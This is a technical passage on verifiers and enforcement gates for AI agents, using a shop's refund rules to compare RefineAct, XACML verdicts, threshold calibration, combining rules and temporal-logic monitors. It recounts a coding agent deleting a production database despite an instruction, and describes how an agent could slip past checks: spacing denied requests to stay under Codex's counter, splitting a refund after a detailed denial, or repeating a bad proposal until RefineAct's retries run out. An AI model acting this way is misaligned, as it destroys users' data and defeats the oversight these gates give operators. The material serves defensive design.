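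Writing conditions by hand for every request would be impractical. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) describes a system that derives them automatically. The paper responds to incidents such as one in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's production database. The user had told the agent to make no destructive changes without permission, but nothing checked its actions against that instruction.

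RefineAct works in three stages. First, a language model translates the request into Prolog, a programming language for logic, as a goal with its parameters and a list of constraints. Second, another model breaks the goal into steps. Each step has a precondition, which must hold before the step, and a postcondition, which becomes true after it. The second model also lists dangerous text patterns, such as a command that deletes every file. Third, a Prolog program compares each proposed action with the patterns and the steps. It approves the action, approves it subject to the user's confirmation, sends it back for revision or rejects it.

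Batole and colleagues illustrate the process with the request "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The first stage records the recipient, the amount, the $1,000 threshold and a constraint called `balance_check`. The second stage produces two steps:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `check_balance` | None | `balance_known(B)` |
| `transfer_money` to Alice, $500 | `balance_known(B)` | `transfer_complete` |

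If the agent proposes the transfer first, the verifier sends it back with the advice to check the balance. Once the agent has checked it, the transfer's precondition holds. But the user's condition was $B > 1000$, and the translated condition requires only that $B$ be known. If the balance is $700, the verifier still finds every precondition satisfied, because the Prolog program correctly checks a condition that was translated wrongly.

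The transfer step also requires the user's confirmation, so a user who remembers the balance might still refuse. In the implementation, however, RefineAct itself inserts the confirmation step into the agent's record, with a statement approving that one call. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that real users would catch the mistake. If the agent fails to produce an acceptable action after three retries, RefineAct also lets it go ahead with its last proposal, unless that proposal is to declare the task finished.

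Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety violation fell from 77% without verification to 39% with it, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the results. Violations remained most common in tasks involving smart-home devices (48%) and finance (47%). Of the 1,081 actions the agents proposed, the verifier sent 292 back for revision, and the agents then produced an acceptable action in 198 of these cases. Verification increased the average time per task from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds.

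The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain. RefineAct checks the agent's actions but also gives it the next step to take, so better planning could account for some of the gain. Batole and colleagues also say the agent ran on o1, a reasoning model, when they describe the implementation, but on the weaker GPT-4o-mini when they describe the comparison. If only the verified agent used o1, part of the gain would come from the stronger model. The only baseline was an agent with no verifier, so the experiment doesn't compare RefineAct with rules written by hand.

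Batole and colleagues did not count translation errors, though they name the faithfulness of the translations as the main threat to the validity of their results. They also suggest that missing preconditions may explain some of the failures in finance. The Prolog interpreter rejects malformed statements, but it accepts `balance_known(B)` because it is well formed. The remaining 39% therefore mixes mistranslated requests with every other cause of failure. To separate them, someone would have to compare each translation with the original request and count the translations that changed the meaning.

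### From a sentence of policy to a testable condition

Oracle's design divides the work of translation between a model and people. A model drafts the rule in a fixed vocabulary, a program checks its form and looks for conflicts and missing cases, and the policy's author approves it before anyone puts it into use. Oracle reports no evaluation, but the division is sensible, because the author is the person most likely to notice a change of meaning. The shop could apply a similar procedure to R2, "a refund above $200 needs a person's approval":

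1. **Define the words.** "Above $200" means more than $200.00 in a single refund. "A person" means an employee with authority over refunds, which excludes the customer. "Approval" means a recorded decision on this exact request.
2. **Name the evidence.** The amount comes from the proposed action and the approval from the shop's own approval records. A statement in the conversation counts for nothing.
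3. **Write the condition.** With $H(a)$ as the request's fingerprint,

$$\text{R2}(a) \iff \text{amount}(a) \le 200 \;\lor\; \exists p\,\big[\text{authorised}(p) \land \text{approved}(p, H(a))\big].$$

4. **Test it on cases.** The policy's author writes down the right result for each case before seeing what the condition gives.
5. **Decide what happens when evidence is missing.** The condition then has three possible results: it holds, it fails or its truth is unknown.

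The most useful cases lie close to the rule's limits or involve doubtful evidence:

| Case | Result of R2 |
|---|---|
| $200.00, no approval | Holds |
| $200.01, no approval | Fails, so an employee must decide |
| $250, with an approval recorded for $240 | Fails, so an employee must decide again |
| $250, and the customer writes that a manager agreed | Fails, so an employee must decide |
| Two refunds of $150 to one customer, on different orders | Holds for each |
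| $80, and the approval records are unavailable | Holds, because no approval is necessary |
| $250, and the approval records are unavailable | Unknown |

The two refunds of $150 may surprise the policy's author, who might have meant $200 per customer. In that case the condition is a mistranslation of the policy, and the author has found the mistake before the agent pays any money. If the condition's result differs from the author's judgment on 3 of 60 cases, the error rate on that set of 60 is 5%. The rate on real refunds may be quite different, since the author chose difficult cases.

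When the approval records are unavailable, the verifier should first try to obtain the evidence, for example by querying the records again. Codex's reviewer can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, although OpenAI says it rarely does. If the evidence is still missing, the shop should hold the $250 refund, because a late refund does less harm than a wrong one. It should also record that R2 was undecided, so that an employee knows to repair the records rather than look for a fault in the refund. Claude Code similarly blocks an action when the classifier returns no usable answer, but the notice differs from the one for an action the classifier judged unsafe.

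## Defining the verdicts and combining them

A verifier that can only allow or deny has no correct answer when missing approval records leave R2 undecided. If it allows a $250 refund, the shop may pay money that nobody approved. If it denies the refund, it tells the agent that the refund breaks a rule, which may be false. Even when the records are available, neither answer fits, because an employee still has to decide on the refund.

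### Ask, abstain and error

The verifier should ask when someone else has the authority to decide, and abstain when the action lies outside what it tests. An *error* means the verifier gave no verdict on an action it should have judged, because it crashed, ran out of time or lacked the evidence.

| Result | Example | What the enforcement point does | Nearest XACML result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | First $80 refund for order 5512 | Runs this exact action | Permit |
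| Deny | Second refund for order 5512 | Discards the action and returns a reason | Deny |
| Ask | $250 refund without approval | Holds the action until an employee decides | None |
| Abstain | A check on refund amounts receives an order lookup | Relies on the other checks, or on a default if there are none | Not applicable |
| Error | The fraud check times out | Tries again, then fails closed or open | Indeterminate |

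XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard for access rules from the standards body OASIS (2013). Its four results also appear in OASIS's draft successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026). An ACAL policy can require several people to approve a large payment, but none of the four results means that the enforcement point should ask them.

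The draft requires the enforcement point to follow a permit or deny result. In the base case it leaves the behaviour for the other two results undefined, so one system can allow an action that another blocks after receiving the same result. A verifier with no starting policy returns "not applicable" for every request. If the enforcement point treats that result as permission, it will allow every request whenever someone forgets to load the policy.

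Missing data can cause a similar failure. Each lookup in an XACML policy has a setting, `MustBePresent`, that determines whether missing data produces "indeterminate" or an empty list. The 2013 standard required the policy's author to choose, but the draft defaults to the empty list. Suppose the shop tests R3 by looking up earlier refunds on an order, and the ledger returns nothing because of a fault. The verifier then gets the same empty list as it would for an order with no refunds, so it allows the duplicate. The shop can avoid this by having the ledger return a count, which is zero for a new order, and by treating a missing count as an error.

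A permit can also carry an *obligation*, something the enforcement point must do as part of carrying out the decision. According to OASIS, the enforcement point may then permit the action only if it understands the obligation and can and will fulfil it. The shop could make R4 an obligation on each refund permit, so that no refund goes out while the message service is down. Whether the agent has kept R4 after the refund but before the message is a separate question about unfinished traces.

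Babu (2026), in *AgentBetta*, describes an agent whose verifier returns PASS, FAIL or INDETERMINATE, with evidence about what went wrong. The verifier checks a task's output after the agent has worked on it, so its results come too late to stop a single action, but they guide the next attempt. After a FAIL or an INDETERMINATE, AgentBetta looks for the cause, such as a missing tool or too little context, and expands only that part of the agent's configuration. In Babu's controlled benchmark, every cause the diagnosis named was real, but it missed others. An enforcement point can also attach evidence to its results, since people can't tell from "indeterminate" alone what to repair.

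Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, show why "not applicable" and "could not decide" need different treatment. Their system turns a recurring desktop task into a program, and two judges review each trial run. One inspects the files and settings the run leaves behind. If a task leaves nothing to inspect, the system skips this judge and relies on the other. If the judge runs but cannot decide, for example because the task was to move a file back to a location that no longer exists, the system counts the trial as a failure.

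### Failing closed or open

If a system fails open, anyone who can break the verifier can get an action through. An attacker who makes the shop's fraud check time out, perhaps by flooding it with requests, would receive refunds that the check normally stops. If the system fails closed, the same attack blocks honest customers' refunds too. Failing open is reasonable only when a bad action does little harm, is easy to reverse or must still pass another safeguard.

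Suh and colleagues' program fails open for the last of these reasons. Before each step that changes something on the computer, it queries a model about whether the step should run now, and if the response contains neither yes nor no, the step runs. They argue that people who automate a repetitive task expect it to run without interruption, so stopping a correct step is worse than running an incorrect one. This argument depends on separate safeguards for irreversible steps, such as a click on "Pay now".

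The choice can also depend on the action. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes a check on changes that AI agents propose to a mobile network, such as putting a radio cell to sleep to save energy. If the check needs extra evidence but lacks the time or data allowance to fetch it, it usually rejects the change. It allows the change only if a middling risk score was the only reason the evidence was needed, the change is reversible and has no unmet prerequisites, and both the score and a cautious estimate of the chance of harm fall below special limits. The shop could similarly pay refunds under $10 while the fraud check is down and hold the rest, with the $2,000 daily limit still in force.

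A system that fails closed should still report errors separately from denials. Codex does this for timeouts, and tells its agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The agent should look for a different method after a denial, but may only need to retry the same one after a timeout.

### Turning a score into a verdict

A model's yes or no hides how close the decision was. Suh and colleagues therefore use the probabilities behind the answer. They take the 20 most likely tokens (words or parts of words) at the point where the model answers, and add up the probabilities of the different spellings of "yes" and of "no". Calling the two sums $P_{\text{yes}}$ and $P_{\text{no}}$, they compute

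$$p_{\text{no}} = \frac{P_{\text{no}}}{P_{\text{yes}} + P_{\text{no}}}$$

and block the step if $p_{\text{no}} \ge \theta$. In their tests, the threshold $\theta$ was 0.78. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.66 and "yes" 0.24, then $p_{\text{no}}$ is about 0.73 and the step runs, even though the model's most likely answer was no.

The threshold comes from calibration data. The verifier first runs in shadow mode, in which it records $p_{\text{no}}$ for every step but blocks nothing. The researchers then sort the runs by whether the task succeeded, and treat every step of a successful run as correct. Let $\text{WBR}(\theta)$, the wrong-block rate, be the share of successful runs in which at least one step would have reached the threshold. With $\epsilon$ as the largest wrong-block rate that the operator will accept, the rule is

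$$\theta^* = \min\{\theta : \text{WBR}(\theta) \le \epsilon\}.$$

Raising $\theta$ can only reduce the number of blocks, both wrong and right. The lowest threshold that blocks at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of successful runs therefore catches the largest number of failing runs. With 200 successful runs and an $\epsilon$ of 5%, at most 10 of them may contain a block. If a threshold of 0.7 would block 14 and 0.8 would block 9, the operator chooses 0.8. How large $\epsilon$ should be depends on how much harm wrong blocks and missed failures do.

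The same threshold had very different effects on two models. At 0.78, one model wrongly blocked at most 8.4% of correct runs in any setting, but it let through 17 of the 24 steps that it should have stopped. The other missed only 6 of the 24 but wrongly blocked between 9.4% and 25.0% of correct runs. A new model therefore needs its own calibration. Twenty-four bad steps are too few to estimate either miss rate precisely. The wrong-block rate counts whole runs, so it is higher than the rate for single actions. If a verifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of steps independently, about 9.5% of 20-step runs will contain a wrong block.

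Two thresholds leave room for a third result. Liu and colleagues compute a risk score between 0 and 1 from how risky the type of change is ($c$), how old the agent's information is ($s$), how much the change conflicts with others ($k$) and how busy the affected equipment is ($u$):

$$r = 0.3c + 0.3s + 0.2k + 0.2u.$$

The check rejects an energy-saving change if its score $r$ is 0.80 or more, permits it if $r$ is 0.30 or less and the other tests agree, and fetches more evidence if $r$ is in between. Putting a cell to sleep is a medium-risk change, with $c = 0.5$. If the agent's information is 15 seconds old, half the permitted age, then $s = 0.5$. With no conflict and equipment at 20% of capacity, $r$ is 0.34, so the check fetches more evidence. With fresh information, $r$ falls to 0.19. Liu and colleagues set the weights and thresholds by hand, so the thresholds don't correspond to any measured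 error rate.

### Rules for combining verdicts

One refund may go through an identity check, an amount limit, a ledger lookup and a fraud check, but the enforcement point needs a single verdict.

| Rule | Combined result |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny if any check denies |
| Permit-overrides | Allow if any check allows |
| First-applicable | The result of the first check that applies |
| Unanimity with veto | Allow if all allow, deny if any denies, otherwise ask a person |
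| Majority | The verdict that more than half of the checks give |

The first three are standard XACML algorithms. Permit-overrides suits a list of exceptions, any one of which is enough to permit the action. It would be unsafe for the shop's four checks, because a customer who had passed the identity check could have any amount. First-applicable would have the same result if the identity check came first.

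The names of combining algorithms can mislead. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*, a page of vendor documentation, describes "deny unless permit", which hides "not applicable" and "indeterminate" results and returns only permit or deny. A single permit is enough for it to return permit, although its name sounds strict. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson complain that XACML's own rules, which OASIS defined in English paragraphs, are also easy to misread, and they wrote a formal version.

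Liu and colleagues use unanimity with veto. Each verifier in their system covers one concern, such as whether neighbouring cells can carry the extra load. For a list of votes $v$ with at least one entry,

$$\text{Quorum}(v) = \begin{cases} \text{approved} & \text{if every } v_i \text{ is approve} \\ \text{conflict} & \text{if some } v_i \text{ is veto} \\ \text{escalate} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

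A conflict means rejection, and escalation sends the decision to a person, as does an empty list.

If any verifier can veto a change, adding verifiers makes a veto more likely. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the chance that a verifier vetoes rises with the risk score and the network's load. At a risk score of 0.3 and half load, each verifier vetoes 24% of changes and escalates 5% of the rest. If the votes are independent, two verifiers both approve 52% of these changes, and four all approve 27%. Because the votes are simulated, these figures illustrate the rule but aren't evidence about real verifiers.

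Majority voting works best when several verifiers answer the same question. Suppose each of three verifiers has a miss rate and a false-block rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote lowers both rates to 2.8%. If any verifier can veto, the miss rate falls to 0.1% but the false-block rate rises to 27.1%. Verifiers that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain from either rule would be smaller.

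Errors complicate every combining rule. In October 2008, a contributor to the OASIS mailing list on XACML objected to counting an error as a denial, because nobody could then tell whether the denial was real or only possible. The contributor proposed recording what the check might have returned without the error. XACML 3.0 has labels for this, which OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* also uses: Indeterminate{D} if the result could have been a denial, Indeterminate{P} if it could have been a permit and Indeterminate{DP} if it could have been either. If a check can only grant exceptions, an error in it can't hide a denial, so deny-overrides can ignore the error when another check permits the action. Deny-overrides can't ignore an error in a fraud check that might have denied the refund.

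### One refund under three rules

Suppose the agent proposes a $250 refund that no employee has approved. The identity and ledger checks return allow, the amount check returns ask, and the fraud check times out.

| Combining rule | Treatment of the timeout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Counts as a denial | Deny |
| Unanimity with veto | Leaves the vote out | Ask, because the other votes are mixed |
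| Majority | Leaves the vote out | Allow, by two votes to one |

The majority result is wrong. The shop would pay $250 without a fraud check or the approval that R2 requires, because two checks on other matters outvoted the one on the amount. The denial is safe but misleading, since the fraud service may need only a few more seconds.

The veto rule gives the best result of the three, but leaving out the missing vote is risky. If the refund were $80, the amount check would return allow, so all three votes received would be approvals and the formula would approve the refund without a fraud check. Liu and colleagues prevent this by rejecting any change that doesn't have all its votes before the deadline. Their full system would therefore also reject the $250 refund, which the formula alone refers to a person.

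For the shop, a better rule takes the results in order of urgency:

1. If any check denies, deny the refund.
2. If a required check fails, try it again, and hold the refund if it keeps failing.
3. If any check asks, refer the refund to an employee.
4. If every required check allows, allow the refund.

A check that abstains doesn't affect the result unless it is required. For the $250 refund, the shop runs the fraud check again before asking the employee. If the check now denies the refund, the employee doesn't need to review the request, but if it allows the refund, the employee decides whether to approve the amount. That approval satisfies only R2, so it cannot replace a fraud check that never ran.

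### After a denial

An agent told only that its action was denied has to guess what to change. Codex gives its agent the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. Liu and colleagues return a structured receipt that states which conditions the action violated, whether and when the agent may retry, and what range of values would be acceptable.

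Detailed reasons can help an agent evade the rule as well as comply with it. If the receipt for the $250 refund gives $200 as the limit, the agent may propose $200 now and $50 later. R3 would stop the second payment, but the first would already have gone out without approval. Liu and colleagues assume that no agent in their network is malicious, but an agent that reads customers' messages may be following an attacker's instructions, so the shop should be more careful about what it reveals. OASIS lets a verifier withhold the names of missing data for security reasons.

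Retries also need a limit. In Liu and colleagues' design, a request with a retry budget of $K$ gets at most $K + 1$ evaluations. The system re-evaluates a request only if something relevant has changed, such as the agent fixing a violated condition or the network being in a different state. Two unchanged requests in a row send the matter to a person. Afoud and Wu's system instead ends the attempt when the budget runs out and names the stage that failed. RefineAct usually runs the last proposal once the retries are used up, so an agent can get a bad action through by continuing to propose it.

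The coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI also count denials across different actions:

| System | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session | The user approves actions manually |
| Codex | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn | The turn ends with a warning |

In Codex, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent can therefore avoid the first limit by mixing harmless requests with bad ones, and the second limit is meant to catch this. But if every sixth request is bad and the reviewer denies it, no 50 consecutive reviews contain more than nine denials, so Codex never stops the turn. Claude Code's session limit would stop the same agent at the 120th action. However, a session limit also penalises long sessions. With a false-block rate of 5%, an agent that does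 nothing wrong can expect to reach 20 denials after about 400 reviewed actions. These limits keep an agent from probing the verifier indefinitely. Whether the agent then completes its task has to be measured separately.

### Denials that consent can and cannot lift

Some denials, such as Claude Code's soft denials but not its hard ones, mean only that the right person hasn't agreed yet. Codex treats the user's consent as evidence. When a user selects one of the ten most recent denials to retry, Codex adds a note of that approval to what the reviewer sees, but the reviewer still decides.

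AgentBetta applies the distinction to the agent's own requests for more authority. If a task fails for lack of permission, the agent can request the narrowest permission that would help, but a separate mechanism must grant the request before the agent gains any authority. Babu rules out even this escalation for operations on the hard-denied list.

The enforcement point handles an ask differently from a denial that consent can lift. After an ask, it keeps the original action and runs it if the person agrees. After such a denial, it discards the action, and the agent has to propose it again once it has consent. The shop should use ask for R2, because an employee is available and the request is complete. It should make R1 a hard denial, because a thief who has taken over a customer's conversation would consent to skipping the identity check.

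Hard denials have to come before asks in the combining rule. Otherwise an employee might spend time approving a refund that the system will refuse anyway, or the approval might override a rule that nobody was supposed to waive. Hard denials also need to be few, or frustrated users may turn the verifier off.

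## Rules about sequences of actions

When the agent has paid the $80 refund but not yet written to the customer, it has neither kept nor broken R4, because R4 covers the whole conversation and the verifier has received only the first part. By contrast, the verifier can check a limit on a single payment at once, using the amount and the approval records. Researchers in runtime verification have worked out which verdicts an unfinished trace can support for rules about order, repetition and later duties. Related theory covers which of these rules a *gate* (a verifier together with its enforcement point) can enforce.

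### The refund rules in temporal logic

Pnueli's *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, dates from 1977 and describes a run of a system as a sequence of events. A formula is true or false of an entire run, which LTL treats as infinite. A conversation that ends still fits, as a run in which nothing happens after the last event. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic needs only a few operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
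|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\,p$ | $p$ holds at the next event |
| $\mathbf{F}\,p$ | $p$ holds now or at some later event |
| $\mathbf{G}\,p$ | $p$ holds now and at every later event |
| $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ | $q$ holds now or later, and $p$ holds at every event until then |

For a conversation about one order, let $v$ mean that the customer passes the identity check, $r$ that the agent pays a refund and $m$ that the agent tells the customer about it. Three of the shop's rules then become

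$$\text{R1} = (\lnot r\,\mathbf{U}\,v) \lor \mathbf{G}\,\lnot r, \qquad \text{R3} = \lnot\mathbf{F}(r \land \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,r), \qquad \text{R4} = \mathbf{G}(r \to \mathbf{F}\,m).$$

R1 requires either that no refund comes before the identity check or that no refund comes at all. R3 forbids a second refund at any point after the first. R4 requires a message at some point after every refund. These formulas cannot express "for each order", so the shop needs a separate copy of R3 for every order.

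R1 needs its second half because the operator $\mathbf{U}$ requires its right-hand side to be true eventually. On its own, $\lnot r\,\mathbf{U}\,v$ would be false of a conversation that is acceptable to the shop, in which a customer asks about delivery times, never logs in and never receives a refund.

### True, false and inconclusive

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), define a version of the logic for unfinished traces, called LTL3 because it has three truth values. For a trace $\tau$ and a formula $\varphi$,

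$$[\tau \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } \tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if no infinite continuation of } \tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A verdict of true or false is final because the definition already accounts for every possible future. Bauer and colleagues argue that a two-valued logic would mislead people, who need to know whether a rule is settled or a violation may still occur.

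The table applies LTL3 to one conversation about order 5512, with no gate in place. The last column adds a deadline to R4, so one of the two events after a refund must be the message. This rule is written $\mathbf{G}(r \to \mathbf{X}\,m \lor \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,m)$.

| Event | R1 | R3 | R4 | R4 with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent looks up the order | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
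| 2. Customer passes the identity check | True | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 3. Agent refunds $80 | True | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 4. Agent looks up the order again | True | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 5. Customer asks for news | True | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | False |
| 6. Agent tells the customer | True | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | False |
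| 7. Agent refunds $80 again | True | False | Inconclusive | False |

R1 becomes true at the identity check because the formula covers only what happens before that check. It stays true even if the customer then hands the laptop to a stranger. If the shop wants a recent identity check for every refund, it needs a different formula, which would never become true because the next refund could always violate it.

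R3 can't become true either, because two more refunds could always follow. The verdict stays inconclusive unless a second refund makes it false. This assumes that any event can follow any other. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), give a more general definition that considers only the continuations a model of the system permits. If the payment service permanently closes an order after 90 days and the verifier's model includes that fact, R3 becomes true when the order closes.

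R4 never receives a final verdict. After any trace, the run can still satisfy R4 if the agent sends a message and pays no more refunds, or violate it if the agent pays a refund and never sends another message. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, prove this for a formula of the same form, in which every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement.

The deadline makes R4 checkable. By event 5, two events have passed without a message, and the late message at event 6 doesn't repair the violation. A shop would more likely set the deadline in minutes, and the second half of Bauer and colleagues' paper extends the three verdicts to a logic with clock times. The verifier then needs a timer that produces an event when the deadline passes, because an agent that has forgotten the message may propose no further actions, and a verifier that runs only when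 the agent proposes one would miss the violation.

### Presumptive verdicts

For R4, the verdict is "inconclusive" both after event 3, when the agent still has to send the customer a message, and after event 6, when it doesn't. A four-valued version of the logic separates these cases. It keeps the final verdicts and splits the inconclusive one by evaluating the formula as if the trace had ended there. *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) calls an unsettled rule *presumably true* if this evaluation gives true and *presumably false* if it gives false. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) uses "currently true" and "currently false", which are less likely to suggest a probability.

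R4 is presumably true after events 1 and 2, presumably false after events 3 to 5, presumably true after event 6 and presumably false again after event 7. The shop has to wait until the conversation closes, but it can then read the latest value as the result and learn whether the agent kept R4, even without a deadline.

The presumptive values are a poor guide during the conversation. Amjad and colleagues object that evaluating an unfinished trace as if it were complete can give arbitrary answers. Their example is a light that flashes on and off forever, with the rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light obeys the rule, but the verdict is presumably false whenever the observation stops at "off". A gate that denied every action with a presumably false result would also make the shop's agent useless. It would deny the first refund, because paying it creates a duty to send a message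 that has not yet been sent.

The presumptive values also depend on details of wording that don't affect the final verdicts. Before the identity check, LTL3 gives "inconclusive" for both R1 and the shorter formula $\lnot r\,\mathbf{U}\,v$. In the four-valued version, R1 is presumably true because there has been no refund, and the shorter formula is presumably false because there has been no identity check.

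### The monitor as a small machine

A program can't examine infinitely many continuations after each event, but it doesn't have to. For any LTL formula, Bauer and colleagues construct a finite-state machine that reads the events one at a time and shows a verdict in each state. Computer scientists call this kind of machine a *Moore machine*. For R1 it has three states:

| State | Verdict | On an identity check | On a refund |
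|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Inconclusive | Go to Verified | Go to Violated |
| Verified | True | Stay | Stay |
| Violated | False | Stay | Stay |

All other events leave the state unchanged. The machine for R3 counts refunds on one order, up to two. Its verdict is "inconclusive" at zero and one and "false" at two. In both cases the verifier stores only the current state and can discard the trace. For R4, the smallest three-valued machine has one state, with the verdict "inconclusive". The four-valued machine has two states, one for when the agent still has to send a message and one for when it doesn't.

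Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, set out the construction step by step:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs satisfying it, and do the same for the formula's negation.
2. For each state of the two automata, test whether any accepted infinite run starts there.
3. Turn each automaton into a machine for finite traces that accepts a trace if it can reach a state that passed the test.
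4. Make both machines deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state, and run them side by side.

The first machine accepts a trace if some continuation of it satisfies the rule, and the second accepts it if some continuation violates the rule. The verdict is false if the first machine rejects the trace, true if the second rejects it, and inconclusive if both accept it.

Bauer and colleagues prove that the resulting monitor gives its verdict at the earliest event that settles the rule, and that no smaller deterministic machine can do this. When they tried the method on a standard collection of formulas from real specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. The computation a monitor needs is therefore rarely an obstacle for rules like the shop's. Writing the right formula and obtaining reliable events are harder.

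### Which rules can get a verdict

A trace is a *good prefix* of a rule if it already settles the rule as true, and a *bad prefix* if it already settles the rule as false. It is an *ugly prefix* if no extension of it can settle the rule. Under the most common definition, from Bauer and colleagues, a rule is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes, so a final verdict always remains possible. R1 and R3 are monitorable, but R4 is not, because every trace, including the empty one, is an ugly prefix of it.

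Amjad and colleagues compare this definition with a weaker one that requires only a single trace with a final verdict. Suppose customers can decline messages at the start, and the shop's rule is "the first event is a refusal of messages, or R4 holds". If the customer declines, the rule is true immediately. Otherwise, the verifier never reaches a verdict. The rule is therefore monitorable only under the weaker definition.

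The older distinction between safety and liveness is more useful for designing a gate. A *safety property* is a rule whose violations can each be detected at some finite point and cannot be undone by later events. R1 and R3 are safety properties, and so is R4 if it has a deadline. A *liveness property* is a rule that any unfinished trace can still satisfy, such as R4 without a deadline. Some rules combine the two. For example, $\lnot r\,\mathbf{U}\,v$ is equivalent to R1 together with $\mathbf{F}\,v$, which requires the customer to eventually pass the identity check. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule about individual runs splits into a safety part and a liveness part, and Amjad and colleagues have used a computer to check a new proof of the theorem.

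Every safety property is monitorable, but a verifier can't detect violations of some monitorable rules. Bollig gives the example $\mathbf{F}\,p \lor \mathbf{G}\,q$. In the shop, such a rule might be "either an employee takes over the conversation at some point, or the agent never pays a refund". The rule is monitorable because an employee could always still take over, which would make it true. For the same reason, the verifier can never conclude that the rule is false. If the agent pays a refund and no employee ever takes over, the run breaks the rule but the verifier never reports a violation.

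The same thing happens if the shop joins R1, R3 and R4 into one rule. The joint rule is monitorable because a second refund could always make it false, but the monitor will still miss an agent that never sends a message. A designer who knows that a rule is monitorable should therefore also check whether every violation the shop cares about produces a bad prefix.

### From judging to enforcing

A monitor that reads the trace would report the second refund at event 7, after the money has gone. A gate runs the same test one step earlier. If $\tau$ is the trace so far and $a$ the proposed action, the gate denies $a$ when

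$$[\tau a \models \varphi] = \text{false}.$$

For the second refund, $\tau a$ contains two refunds on order 5512 and R3 is false, so the gate denies the action and the trace stays at six events. The gate allows an action if the result is true or inconclusive and its other checks pass. An inconclusive result means only that the rest of the run could still satisfy or violate the rule. If the gate denied actions with inconclusive results, R3 would block every first refund, because R3 is never true.

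The gate should test all the rules together as well as one at a time. Suppose the shop limits the agent to three messages in a conversation. The agent has used all three and now proposes a refund. R4 and the limit are each inconclusive on their own. But if the agent pays the refund, R4 requires it to inform the customer, which would take a fourth message, so no continuation satisfies both rules. A monitor for the combined formula gives "false" and the gate denies the refund, whereas separate monitors would allow the refund and then deny the message. As Amjad and colleagues explain, the LTL3 values of a formula's parts don't always determine the value of the whole.

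Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules any mechanism of this type can enforce. His mechanisms watch the steps of a program and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. They know nothing about the program's future or about the runs it might have had instead. Three requirements follow:

1. The rule must be a test that each run passes or fails separately, because the mechanism sees only one run.
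2. If a partial run fails the test, every extension of it must fail too. The program might stop at that point, so the mechanism can't let a bad partial run continue in the hope that it will improve.
3. A run that fails must do so after finitely many steps, because the mechanism has to act at some particular moment.

Any rule that meets all three is a safety property, so a mechanism that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. A gate for an agent usually refuses one action and lets the agent try another. Schneider notes that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one is not materially different from terminating the run, so his result covers these gates too.

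R4 fails the second requirement. A run that ends after the refund but before the message breaks R4, but the same run complies if it continues and the message is sent. In a similar example from Schneider on computer security, the rule that no user is denied a resource forever is not a safety property, but it becomes one if it sets a fixed maximum wait.

Rules that compare different runs fail the first requirement. Suppose the shop requires that the agent's refund decisions not depend on a customer's nationality. A single conversation can't violate this rule, because a violation is a difference between what the agent did and what it would have done if the customer's nationality had been different. Schneider makes the same point about rules against leaking information, and observes that a mechanism can enforce only a stricter rule. For example, the shop could prevent the agent from ever reading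 a customer's nationality. This stricter rule is a safety property, but it would also stop the agent from using the information for harmless purposes, such as choosing a language.

A stricter rule can always replace an unenforceable one in this way, but it can be absurdly restrictive. For example, a gate could enforce R4 by denying every refund, since the agent would then never have to send a message about one.

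To specify enforceable rules, Schneider uses *security automata*, machines that reject a step if the current state has no transition for it. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The machine starts in a state that permits everything and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the mechanism stops the program if it tries to send a message. The same two states would keep an agent from passing on a confidential document. A security automaton may have infinitely many states, unlike a finite-state monitor, so it can keep a running total to enforce a rule such as the shop's $2,000 daily limit.

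### Suppressing and inserting actions

An enforcement point can edit a program's actions as well as refuse them. *Edit automata* are machines that sit between a program and its surroundings, suppressing some of the program's actions and inserting others on its behalf. They can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

The shop could apply this power to R4 by holding back each refund until the agent has also written the message. When the agent proposes a refund, the enforcement point suppresses it. Once the agent has written the message, the enforcement point pays the refund and then sends the message. If the agent never writes one, the customer gets neither, and the run visible from outside still satisfies R4. This needs no deadline, because the duty to send a message doesn't begin until the message is ready.

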